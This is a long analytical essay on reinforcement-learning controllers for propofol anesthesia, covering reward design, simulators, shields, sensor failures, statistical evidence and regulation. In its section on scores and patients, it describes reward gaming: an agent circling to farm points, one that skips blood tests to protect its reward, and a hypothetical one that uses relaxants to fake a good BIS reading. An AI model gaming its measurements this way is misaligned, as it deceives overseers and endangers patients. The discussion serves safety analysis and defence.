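A few errors cause lasting harm. Someone who was awake and paralyzed during surgery may remember it for life, and a frail patient may not recover from a long spell of low blood pressure. Other errors are harmless, but a simple reward does not reflect this difference. The Stanford volunteer agent lost one point of reward for each point of BIS error at every five-second step. With a target of 50 and ignoring discounting, it would lose 480 points (12 × 40) for one minute at a BIS of 90, when the patient is probably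 awake, and the same 480 points (120 × 4) for ten harmless minutes at a BIS of 54.

Squaring the errors would penalize the minute awake ten times as heavily as the ten minutes at 54, which still seems far too little. A designer can add a larger penalty for awareness, but then has to decide how much slightly deep anesthesia to accept to avoid a minute of it. The designer of a Go program doesn't face this choice, because every loss counts the same.

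### Approximate rules

A computer can simulate Go exactly, so a program can practice on the real game. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) contrasts games, which have clearly defined rules, with biological systems, which have so many unknown variables that researchers often cannot build a detailed model of a clinical problem. The paper also describes MuZero, a program that plays at a very high level without a full model of its environment. MuZero still practiced on real games, so the true rules decided what happened after each move. An anesthesia agent practices on equations or hospital records, and neither reproduces a patient exactly.

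Riachi and colleagues describe an agent that was misled by the intensive care records from which it learned to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reward penalized high organ failure scores, and it recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians had treated those patients aggressively, so the records linked aggressive treatment with high scores and contained no cases showing what happens without it. A program learning a game would have discovered this kind of error by trying the weaker move and losing.

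A simulator does not have to be exact, because feedback corrects many of its errors. The agent tested on volunteers was trained on one simulated patient, yet it kept most of the 15 volunteers fairly close to their targets. The volunteers closely resembled that patient, but the study still shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on people. Simulator errors matter most where feedback comes too late or the reading is wrong.

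### Eight thousand years of practice

The volunteer agent trained on 50 million simulated episodes of 5,000 seconds each, or about 7,900 years of anesthesia. The computer ran them about 400,000 times faster than real time. Running that many episodes on patients instead would have required every general anesthetic given in Japan for 21 years.

Moore and colleagues expected the untrained agent's dosing decisions to be "arbitrarily poor". An agent that picked among its 15 infusion rates at random would average 18 mg of propofol a minute over an 83-minute episode. In the 75 kg training patient, that is 14.5 mg/kg per hour, nearly 50% above the manufacturer's recommended maximum. Most of the danger comes from an unfinished policy that doses wrongly for minutes at a time. The random choices that continued throughout training, about 500 million of them, would have been less dangerous, since each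 lasted five seconds and delivered at most 5 mg.

The figure of 7,900 years is due more to the algorithm than to anesthesia, since Lowery and Faisal's general policy needed only 50 simulated operations. A large hospital does that many in a few days, but no ethics board would let an agent learn on them from scratch. Because researchers train their agents on simulators or records, this early learning has harmed no patients. Patients would be harmed later if the agent had learned something false from the simulator or the records.

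An agent that goes on learning during treatment, as Lowery and Faisal proposed, must try doses on real people. Safe exploration is the branch of RL that limits what such an agent may try. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* calls random exploration incompatible with the operating room and describes several safeguards. One is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost c and a limit d to the usual goal:

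maximize the expected sum of r, provided that the expected sum of c is at most d

Suppose c counts the minutes in which mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, and d limits the average to 2 minutes per operation. A policy that leaves 99 patients with no such minutes and one patient with 200 meets the limit, because the average is exactly 2.

Shielding is a stricter method, in which a filter between the agent and the pump blocks any action it can prove unsafe, such as an infusion rate that would raise the predicted effect-site concentration above 4 µg/mL. Like a predictive controller's limits, the shield depends on its drug model, and a strict ceiling may leave a resistant patient too lightly anesthetized. According to the review, adaptive or probabilistic shields can ease this trade-off.

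Underdosing is harder to block, because stopping the pump is then dangerous. A shield would also need a minimum dose, but AsisTIVA's minimum kept one patient's BIS below 35 for much of an operation. Another safeguard is to remove unsafe episodes from the agent's training data, but this may leave the agent with few examples of recovery. Schamberg and colleagues suggested that a first test outside simulation could use non-human subjects, with standard limits on the dose.

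### The score and the patient

In Go, the score matches the objective, which is to win, but in other games the two can differ. Riachi and colleagues describe an agent that earned points for hitting targets along a racetrack. The targets reappeared in one spot, so the agent circled there, collecting points, and never finished the race.

In medicine, a controller's reward nearly always has to use a stand-in for the outcome that matters. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that an agent rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target may give harmful amounts of the drugs that raise it. BIS has a similar weakness. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* points out that it mainly reflects activity in the brain's outer layer. It may miss other parts of anesthesia, such as whether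 the patient will move or how the heart and circulation are responding. *Predicting anesthetic infusion events using machine learning* argues that a controller guided only by the anesthetic's effect ignores other vital signs that anesthesiologists have to consider.

Some agents can also influence the measurements used to judge them. In another example from Riachi and colleagues, an agent that chooses a patient's tests might stop suggesting blood tests, because a bad result would lower its reward. A propofol controller cannot switch off the BIS monitor, but an agent that also gave muscle relaxants might be able to lower the reading, because relaxants can reduce BIS without making the patient any less conscious. The study *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* cites an experiment by Messner and co-workers in which the reading fell in three volunteers who were awake.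 If an agent were rewarded only for keeping BIS near 50, it could learn to respond to a reading of 65 by giving more relaxant. The reading would fall, but the patient would be as conscious as before and unable to move. No system is known to have done this, and the three-drug systems tested in patients use dosing rules that people wrote.

### Two sensor failures traced through the loop

A false reading can also mislead a controller that doses only propofol. The table shows two patients who start at a true BIS of 50. In one, muscle activity adds 15 points to the reading. In the other, a muscle relaxant or some other cause lowers it by 20. The concentrations come from the S-shaped curve used throughout, and the results apply to any controller that keeps adjusting the dose until the reading is back on target.

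| | Reading 15 points too high | Reading 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 65 | 30 |
| Controller's response | More propofol | Less propofol |
| Final reading | 50 | 50 |
| Final true BIS | 35 | 70 |
| Change in effect-site concentration | 2.65 to 3.37 µg/mL (+27%) | 2.65 to 1.90 µg/mL (−28%) |

The patient's forehead muscles tense, and the BIS monitor shows 65. The controller speeds up the infusion. Over the next few minutes the patient's true BIS sinks to 35, and blood pressure probably falls as well. The muscle activity raises the reading to 50, so the controller holds the higher rate. When the muscle activity ends, the reading drops to 35 and the pump stops, but the excess propofol takes time to clear. A healthy patient would probably tolerate this, but a frail one might not.

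The other patient's true BIS climbs to 70 as the controller withdraws propofol. The patient may start to wake but, if paralyzed, cannot show it by moving. Pulse and blood pressure might rise, but a controller that receives only BIS would not respond. Some of the Stanford volunteers experienced a harmless version of this when they fell asleep naturally.

Suxamethonium, a fast-acting muscle relaxant, might cause both failures in turn, because it makes the muscles twitch before it paralyzes them. The suxamethonium study grew out of the observation that BIS jumped after the twitching and then fell. The jump comes at about the time the breathing tube is placed, and the study warns that it may prompt anesthesiologists to give more anesthetic. A controller could make the same mistake, and the extra propofol would take effect just as BIS fell.

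Once the BIS reading has settled, the usual scores are perfect for both patients. The only clue is that the infusion rate has changed by about a quarter with nothing in the surgery to explain it. With a fixed infusion rate, the anesthesiologist would have seen an odd BIS reading and could have looked for the cause, but the closed loop removes that warning by bringing the reading back to normal.

A PID controller would make the same errors, so they are not an argument against learning in particular, but they do show a gap in how researchers tested the learned policy. In their 1,000 simulated patients, Moore and colleagues represented resistance to propofol by adding a constant to BIS. Persistent muscle activity affects the reading in much the same way. Giving more propofol is right for a resistant patient but wrong for one with tense muscles, and the test would have scored it as a success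 in both cases.

### What Go programs lost to

An anesthesia controller that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would never reach the market, although a Go program that loses only one game in 100 is superb. Average performance is also a poor guide to where a system will fail, even for the strongest Go programs.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo, a freely available program far stronger than any human. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that it fails to defend, then captures the ring. It won 97 percent of its games against one 2022 version. The attack could still succeed even when KataGo had enough computation to examine ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

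Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. One, which KataGo's developers had already begun using, was to include ring positions in the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but the researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8 percent as much computing as the defense had taken, and it won 92 percent of games.

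For the next defense, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used for the defender, then beat it 81 percent of the time. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but ring attacks beat that as well.

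The defenses stopped the known attacks and made new ones harder to find, particularly when the defender searched more deeply before each move. But the programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, and people found all the variations about equally easy to defend against.

A different kind of attack exploited a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of that rule, even though its inputs marked the forbidden moves. A network may not use the information it is given, so adding blood pressure to a dosing agent's inputs would not by itself make the agent protect the circulation.

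The comparison with games is less alarming because patients do not search for a controller's weak spots. A fault that an attacker can trigger in nine games out of ten might affect one patient in 10,000. But a fault that rare is easy to miss, because a test on 1,000 random simulated patients has a 90 percent chance of including no one affected by it. Simulating more patients would help only if the simulator can produce the fault. Some unusual conditions also recur predictably, since every operation that uses suxamethonium may produce the same misleading sequence of readings.

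The comparison with Go applies best to large networks. The volunteer agent's policy amounted to a chart with perhaps 400 usable entries, and a person could check them all for absurd doses, which nobody can do for a network with 19 continuous inputs. Even for the chart, that check would not show whether a given reading was accurate.

### How many patients it takes

When none of n patients has come to serious harm, the true rate of harm may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

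upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the short version of the formula, when n is above 30, to surgeons who report series without complications. The full formula is better for smaller n.

| Patients without serious harm | Upper 95% bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
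| 100 | 3% |
| 1,600 | 1 in 530 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The Stanford group had 15 volunteers, and the French group had reportedly treated about 1,600 patients without adverse events by 2011. Ruling out a rate of harm above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients, all of them unharmed. If one were harmed, the bound would rise to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the study would need about 47,000 patients to bring it back down. The calculation also applies only to people like those in the study, so data from 30,000 young patients would provide little evidence about the risk to people over 80. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule can be used for subgroups such as an age group.

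Hospital records cover many patients but can provide little evidence about a new treatment policy. Gottesman and colleagues found that of 3,855 patients with sepsis, only the equivalent of a few dozen contributed to an estimate of how a new policy would perform. Even if none of those few dozen were harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be several percent.

The table's 18 percent for the volunteer agent is an upper bound on the rate of harm, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet happened, analysts should use everything else they know and report the full range of uncertainty, because a deliberately cautious bound can distort later decisions. With only 15 patients, however, that earlier knowledge determines the answer. If an analyst treats the simulations and the long experience with propofol as equivalent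 to about 1,000 real patients without harm, the bound falls from 18 percent to 0.3 percent, almost entirely because of that assumption. For a learned policy, much of the evidence for that assumption would have to come from the simulator.

### Replies

A hospital can remove the danger of exploration by freezing the policy before the agent treats anyone, as Moore and colleagues did. The policy still keeps any mistakes it learned earlier, and every hospital that installs it gets the same ones. Anesthesiologists make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one in the same situation. Freezing also doesn't address the concern of Gottesman and colleagues that a policy may work poorly at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if treatment has changed.

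An anesthesiologist will also be in the room, which is a strong safeguard against gross errors, such as a pump running at full speed in a patient who is already deeply anesthetized. The safeguard is weaker against the two sensor failures, because BIS looks normal in both. It may also weaken if people come to trust a machine that is usually right.

It would be unfair to expect a learned controller to be perfect, since PID controllers and tired doctors also make mistakes. No controlled trial has shown that any closed-loop propofol system causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. Strictly requiring 30,000 patients without serious harm would have kept PID controllers out of surgery too. But engineers can calculate a PID controller's margins for a given set of patient models, while for a neural network they mostly rely on simulation.

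Withholding a better controller would also harm patients. Cai and colleagues point out that anesthesiologists are in short supply and routinely look after more than one patient at a time, which adds to burnout and the risk of mistakes. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 is aware during surgery and that a new controller would prevent half of these cases. In a country with Japan's 2.38 million general anesthetics a year, each year of delay would then lead to about 1,200 avoidable cases of awareness.

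The arithmetic is sound, but no trial has shown that a closed loop prevents any cases of awareness, let alone half of them. The argument for a learned controller is weaker still, because a hospital could use a conventional closed loop instead of relying on an overworked anesthesiologist, and nobody has shown in patients that a learned policy does better than a conventional loop.

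## What a learned controller must show before clinical use

Engineers can place a supervisory layer between a learned policy and the pump. This separate, simpler program checks each proposed dose and the signal it is based on, and can reduce the dose, replace it or return control to the anesthesiologist. Because the layer doesn't depend on how the controller calculates the dose, it can work with a neural network as easily as with a PID controller.

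### Limits on predicted concentration

A maximum infusion rate does little to protect a patient who has already received a lot of propofol, whereas a limit on the predicted effect-site concentration accounts for earlier doses. The safety layer runs a drug model alongside the controller and calculates which infusion rates would keep the predicted concentration within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 4 µg/mL, the blood concentration is 5 and the effect-site concentration is 3. The table uses the one-minute equations from the section on model-predictive control. The pump runs at the proposed rate for one minute and then stops.

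| Proposed rate (mg/min) | Effect site after 1 min (µg/mL) | After 2 min | After 3 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.12 |
| 30 | 3.67 | 3.98 | 3.88 |
| 60 | 3.94 | 4.60 | 4.63 |

All three rates keep the concentration within the limit for the next minute. But at 60 mg/min, the concentration exceeds the limit a minute later, even though the pump has stopped. The layer therefore has to check more than one minute ahead, and in this example it would allow no more than about 31 mg/min.

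The British Columbia group built such a layer around its PID controller. In *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, van Heusden, West and colleagues set propofol concentration limits of 1.5 and 8 µg/mL for patients who also receive remifentanil. The lower limit is close to the roughly 1.6 µg/mL at which patients tend to wake after an infusion stops. The upper limit reflects propofol's effect on the circulation.

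The group expected unusual patients to reach these limits, which would alert the anesthesiologist to decide what to do. One patient in its series of 45 adults responded to stimulation during induction and reached 8 µg/mL. Another cleared propofol slowly, and the predicted concentration fell to 1.5 µg/mL while the depth index stayed below 40. The lower limit prevented a further reduction that this patient probably needed. The group lowered the limit to 1 µg/mL. A minimum dose meant to prevent awareness can overdose a patient who clears propofol slowly. If clearance is half the modeled rate, a prediction of 1.5 µg/mL during a long infusion corresponds to a true concentration of about 3 µg/mL.

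### The 2018 system

*Design and Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia System With Robust Control* (West, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) reports the group's fullest clinical test of the layer, in 127 adults having elective surgery, with a median age of 64. The controller dosed propofol from the NeuroSense depth index, within upper and lower limits on the predicted effect-site concentration. In the first phase, patients received remifentanil from an adjustable target-controlled infusion (TCI) pump. The team used those data to design a second controller, which adjusted remifentanil to counteract rapid rises in the index.

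| | Remifentanil by TCI | Remifentanil by closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 75 |
| Median time within 10 points of target (%) | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| Median global score (lower is better) | 18.3 | 14.6 |
| Patients who reached the lower propofol limit | 30 (58%) | 51 (68%) |

Control was better in the second phase, but the phases ran one after the other, so something other than the remifentanil controller may have contributed. The confidence interval for the gain in time on target ran from 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points. The study had no manually controlled group.

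The lower limit was active at some point in 81 of the 127 patients, so the layer was a routine part of dosing, and the scores measure the controller and the layer together. Testing a learned policy in simulation without its layer would test a different system from the one used on patients.

The counts do not show whether the limit helped these patients. The limit would help a patient if a falsely low reading had led the controller to withhold propofol, but it would harm a patient who needed very little propofol. To distinguish these cases, a trial would have to record how long the limit was active and how the index and blood pressure changed during that time.

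### Lost signals and handover

Temporary hardware failures are also routine. In a case that van Heusden's team called typical, electrocautery interrupted the depth-of-anesthesia signal 14 minutes after the start, and the propofol syringe ran out at 27 minutes.

The layer therefore has to detect readings that are missing, frozen or too noisy to use. Suppose the reading freezes at 60 with a target of 50. The integral term of the earlier example PID controller would raise the infusion rate by 1 mg/min every minute, or by 10 mg/min after ten minutes. If the monitor sent a zero for a missing value, a neural network could treat it as electrical silence in the brain and stop the propofol.

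When the layer detects a fault, the system enters its fallback mode. Stopping the pump is a poor fallback in anesthesia. With the first section's single-dose constants, a patient held at a BIS of 50 would reach 66 three minutes after the pump stopped and 82 after five. Real patients would lighten more slowly because drug returns from the tissues, but the anesthesiologist would still have limited time to respond.

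Holding the last infusion rate when the signal fails can be unsafe, because that rate may be a temporary peak. The example PID controller briefly gave 14 mg/min to a patient who had needed 8 mg/min before a surgical stimulus. If the signal had failed at that moment, the pump would have continued at 14 mg/min. A safer fallback would hold a recent average rate, or use TCI to hold the predicted concentration.

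The US FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives a similar example. If a sensor disconnects, the device can notify the user and continue at a predetermined level without feedback. It should also display why it switched, how much drug it has given and the patient's recent vital signs. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the clinician to enter any doses given by hand. Otherwise the layer's predicted concentration would be too low, and its upper limit would allow too much drug.

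### A learned policy inside the layer

The shield described in the previous section is a layer of this kind. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is separate from the learning algorithm, so designers can choose any algorithm. When a proposed action is unsafe, a shield can substitute a default action or the nearest safe one, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). If the policy proposed 60 mg/min in the example above, the pump would deliver about 31. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports that some researchers in intensive care sedation already use rules that can veto a learned policy's actions.

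As long as the layer's software and the pump work, the predicted concentration will stay within the limits even if the network proposes absurd doses. This guarantee is useful because nobody can inspect the network's policy completely, but it covers only the predicted concentration, and the patient's true concentration may differ.

The permitted range is also wide. Without an opioid, the standard S-curve gives a BIS of about 81 at 1.5 µg/mL and 6 at 8 µg/mL. In the two sensor failures traced in the previous section, the effect-site concentration settled at 3.37 and 1.90 µg/mL, so neither would have triggered the British Columbia limits. The layer protects against gross errors, but protection against moderate ones still depends on the policy, the sensor and the anesthesiologist.

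The controller must also receive the dose that the safety layer allowed as an input, or it will calculate from doses the patient never received. In a PID controller, this problem is called windup. Van Heusden's team compared three remedies in simulation, including the classical one, which corrects the integral term by the gap between the requested and delivered doses. A more elaborate method guaranteed stability, but not an adequate response to surgical stimulation. When surgery stimulated a simulated patient who had spent a long time at the lower limit, this method responded too weakly, while the classical one responded well.

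A network that uses past doses as inputs also needs the amounts actually delivered. An agent trained behind a shield may never encounter some states and may become too cautious, while one trained without a shield will first encounter overrides in use. Either way, designers have to test the policy and shield as one system.

### Proving that a safe dose remains

The table of proposed rates illustrates the viability kernel, a concept from formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits. The kernel is the set of states from which some sequence of doses can keep the system within those limits. After a minute at 60 mg/min, the effect-site concentration is 3.94 µg/mL, still below the limit of 4, but this state is outside the kernel because no later dose can keep the concentration below the limit. As long as the system stays inside the kernel, a safe dose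 is available.

Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, applied this idea to blood pressure. An ordinary controller doses freely while the patient's predicted state is well inside the kernel, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. To avoid abrupt switching, the system can blend the two:

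dose = (1 − ζ)·ordinary dose + ζ·safe dose

The delivered dose is a weighted average of the doses from an ordinary controller and a safety controller. The safety controller's weight, ζ, rises from 0 to 1 as the patient's state nears the edge of the safe region. When ζ is 0.25, an ordinary dose of 20 mg/min and a safe dose of 4 mg/min give 16 mg/min. The safety proof concerns the safety controller, so the ordinary controller could be a neural network.

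Yousefi's team did not assume that it had the right model of each patient. It used a set of models fitted to at-risk patients and allowed only doses that were safe for every model in the set. The system then ruled out models that disagreed with the patient's measured blood pressure by more than 17 percentage points. In this invented example, the measured pressure has fallen by 20 percent so far:

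| Model | Predicted fall so far (%) | Highest safe rate (mg/min) | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| B | 25 | 9 | Yes |
| C | 45 | 2 | No |

The system permits only 2 mg/min while all three models are in the set. Ruling out model C raises the limit to 9 mg/min. If the blood pressure signal is lost, the system rules out no models and keeps the limit low.

The team simulated nine patients, using a PID controller as the ordinary controller. When the safety system limited the fall in blood pressure to 50 percent and kept every model in the set, it blocked induction in most patients. After it began ruling out models, induction succeeded in all nine, and the depth index settled between 40 and 60.

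However, the proof assumes that the patient matches one of the models and that the pharmacokinetic model is correct. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may be unrealistic. The 50 percent limit is also loose. For a patient who starts at a mean arterial pressure of 90 mmHg, it permits a fall to 45 mmHg, far below the 65 mmHg threshold used in several studies described earlier. With limits of 30 or 40 percent, some patients could not complete induction even when the system had a perfect model of each patient. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because the drug itself lowers blood pressure as it induces anesthesia. *A formalized safety system for closed-loop anesthesia with pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic constraints* (2019) concludes that a fast induction without low blood pressure may require a second drug to support the circulation.

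Other proofs require more of the controller. In *An Explicit Reference Governor Scheme for Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues (2019) add a safety unit that guarantees against overdosing, but they add it to a loop that is already stable. The designers of a neural-network controller would first have to prove that their own loop is stable.

### What the FDA asks

The 2023 guidance covers any device that adjusts treatment from a measurement of the patient, including anesthetic infusion guided by an EEG. Its recommendations are not binding. It asks manufacturers to analyze hazards from three sources:

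- **The patient.** People differ in their response to a drug, and one person's response changes over time. Other drugs and surgery disturb it further. The drug also affects more than the controlled variable, as when propofol lowers blood pressure.
- **The device.** Sensors produce artifacts and lose accuracy, pumps deliver the wrong amount, components stop communicating, and attackers may exploit weak security.
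- **The user.** People may trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or misunderstand which mode the device is in.

The guidance also covers the masking problem from the previous section, in which a closed loop keeps the reading normal and no alarm sounds. The FDA therefore recommends that the display show current and past doses. For a propofol controller, an alert for unexplained changes in infusion rate might expose a false BIS reading.

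For control algorithms, the agency asks manufacturers to specify response time, overshoot, settling time and remaining error, then show that the device meets those specifications in foreseeable worst cases. It recommends considering limits on the dose, the rate of change and the total amount given, including drug that has not yet taken effect. It also warns that rules tested with doses changed at one frequency may behave differently at another. If a study supported hourly dose changes, a device that makes them more often needs further justification. The same concern applies to policies learned from hourly intensive care records.

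In its guidance, the agency expressly makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises manufacturers to consult it about a learned controller's design and test plan before applying, and asks them to describe the model, the training process, how they divided the data and how well the data represent the intended patients. The Chengdu policy's designers would find it hard to show that their data are representative, because they kept only 1,293 of 6,303 neurosurgical operations. Because the guidance sets no standard for learned controllers, a manufacturer cannot tell in advance how much evidence will be enough.

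### IEC 60601-1-10

The FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers, for most of the engineering process. The standard covers disturbance analysis, fallback modes, alarms, usability and logging of the controller's variables. It also covers the instructions for use, which should help clinicians understand how the device works well enough to anticipate when it is reaching its limits.

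A learned policy can meet many of these requirements without being interpretable. A log of readings, proposed doses, delivered doses and overrides has the same form for any controller. Giving the anesthesiologist a mental model of the policy is harder. An anesthesiologist can learn that a PID controller raises the dose when BIS is high or rising. Schamberg's 2020 network might allow a similar explanation because it learned a nearly straight boundary between dosing and not dosing, but a network with 19 inputs may respond to combinations of inputs that its designers cannot describe.

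### Tests on virtual patients and real hardware

The FDA accepts that developers cannot test every dangerous situation in animals or people, and describes three kinds of testing with patient models. Analytical methods use equations to calculate stability or margins. Fully virtual testing simulates the patient, sensor, controller and pump. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a simulated patient interacts with the real device.

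Hardware tests can expose delays and faults that a simulation leaves out. A device measures how much drug the real pump delivers and passes that amount to the patient model, which calculates the effect. A signal generator then sends the real monitor a signal that reflects this effect. For BIS, the signal must be an artificial or recorded EEG, because the monitor calculates the score from the EEG. Developers could add muscle activity or electrocautery noise to the signal and observe how the whole system responds.

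According to the guidance, the patient model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it. Most of the learned propofol controllers described earlier would not meet this expectation, because their designers trained and tested them on the same equations.

The patient model needs its own evidence. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019), a review by FDA researchers, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the computer solves the equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether they are the right equations. Validation compares the model's predictions with real data, preferably data not used to build it. Tuning a model until it fits 50 recordings only calibrates it, so its predictions must still be tested on new recordings.

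How much evidence a model needs depends on its context of use, meaning the question it is used to answer. A model for comparing early designs can be rough, while one that helps decide which patients may use the device needs much stronger evidence. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40 standard takes this approach, requiring more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm.

Parvinian and colleagues found that researchers who modified existing models of the circulation rarely checked whether the new versions still behaved realistically. The same mistake is easy to make with virtual patients for anesthesia. A program can produce 1,000 patients by varying a few constants, but it may generate combinations of values that no real patient has and miss others that real patients do have.

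Errors in the model matter more for a learned controller because the policy itself is learned from the model. A PID controller tuned on a faulty model still follows a simple rule, but an RL agent can learn to exploit any feature of the model that raises its reward, including an error. Evidence that the model is credible should therefore cover the states that occur most often under the finished policy, which may differ from those in the validation data.

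### Automation bias and the anesthesiologist

Fallback modes rely on a person who notices the problem and can take over. The FDA guidance names four ways automation can weaken that safeguard. Automation bias is a tendency to believe automated information without checking it. Complacency means monitoring the machine less often or less carefully. Loss of situational awareness is a poorer understanding of the patient's or device's state. Skill degradation is the decline of abilities that people no longer use.

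These problems can make each other worse. An anesthesiologist who rarely adjusts propofol by hand gets less practice for when the EEG signal fails. The failure may also come with little warning, during a difficult part of the operation, after an hour in which the machine needed no attention.

If a manufacturer relies on the user to recognize an emergency and intervene, the FDA wants human-factors testing to show that users can do it. For a propofol controller, researchers could add 15 points of muscle artifact to the BIS reading in a simulated operation, then measure how many anesthesiologists noticed, how long they took and whether they corrected the dose.

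The guidance also suggests letting trainees experience complacency and automation failures in practice sessions. But some errors may appear only in real use, so it recommends recording how users respond to faults during clinical studies.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy is easier to review, as Moore's group argued, but it can become outdated, and the manufacturer may want to retrain it. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

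A plan for a propofol policy might permit retraining on records from more hospitals, with the same inputs and dose limits. Each new version would have to match the old one on a fixed set of virtual patients and on hardware tests. Adding control of remifentanil would probably fall outside such a plan because it would change what the device does.

Controllers that learn during treatment are harder to fit into this scheme. If a controller adapts to one patient and resets before the next, its adaptation algorithm stays fixed, so developers can test it repeatedly on virtual patients, as they can with the Ghent controller. A controller that carries its learning from one patient to the next may reach a policy that nobody has tested. Versions at different hospitals could also diverge.

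Changing the policy also weakens the evidence from earlier patients. If 1,000 patients receive one version without serious harm, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of serious harm is about 3 in 1,000. If the manufacturer then retrains the policy, those results are evidence about the new version only if it doses in much the same way. With an update every 1,000 patients, no single version would be used on enough patients to provide strong evidence about rare harm.

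A frozen policy, perhaps with bounded adaptation within each patient, is the reasonable choice for a first clinical system. Continuous learning would make the rest of the evidence harder to interpret, and its benefit is still hypothetical.

### European rules in December 2026

Two European laws cover a learned propofol controller. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) places closed-loop treatment systems in class III, the highest risk class, so an independent body must assess them before sale. The AI Act adds requirements for AI. Manis (2026) explains in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale* that both laws apply to medical devices that use AI but are structured differently. The MDR starts from the manufacturer's declared purpose for the device.

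The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent assessment, or is itself such a product. Requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and overseers must be able to guard against automation bias. Like the US scheme, the Act allows for changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment.

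These high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation adopted this year moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The date was moved partly because the technical standards are late. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the other standards for high-risk systems are still in development.

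Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly postponed the AI Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems rather than removing them. The European Union is also revising the MDR. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that the TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, warned in September that this reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act. A manufacturer starting now therefore has a stable duty to meet the MDR's requirements for a class III device, but cannot be sure which AI rules will apply when the product is ready.

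### From simulation to supervised dosing

The FDA guidance leaves clinical study design to discussion with each manufacturer. The evidence reviewed so far suggests testing a controller in stages, and exposing patients to the risks of each stage only after fixing the errors that the previous stage can detect.

A learned controller should first be tested in simulations designed to make it fail. The virtual patients should come from models not used in training, preferably ones fitted to recordings of individuals. The tests should include surgical stimulation, changing drug sensitivity, lost signals, muscle artifact and an empty syringe. A well-tuned PID or model-predictive controller should be put through the same tests inside the same safety layer. If the learned controller does no better, there is little reason to accept its extra uncertainty. The worst cases should then be repeated on the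 complete device with real hardware.

The policy can next run during operations with its recommendations hidden from the anesthesiologist. This test would reveal impossible doses, missing inputs and patients unlike those in the training data. Like Schamberg's nine recordings, it cannot show whether the policy would keep a patient at the target.

Once anesthesiologists can see the recommendations, the study tests how they and the policy perform together. Investigators should measure how often anesthesiologists accept good and bad advice and whether they become less critical over time. They can insert bad recommendations into simulated operations, where no patient is at risk. High agreement alone would be weak evidence, since it could mean either that the advice is good or that anesthesiologists have stopped checking it.

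Supervised automatic dosing should start with a frozen policy, a tested safety layer and an anesthesiologist responsible for only one patient. The first operations should not require a muscle relaxant, so that a patient who becomes too lightly anesthetized can move. In Absalom's 2002 study of hip and knee surgery, movement alerted the team when one patient began to wake. Frail patients and those who need paralysis should come later, because errors do more harm to frail patients and are harder to notice in paralyzed ones.

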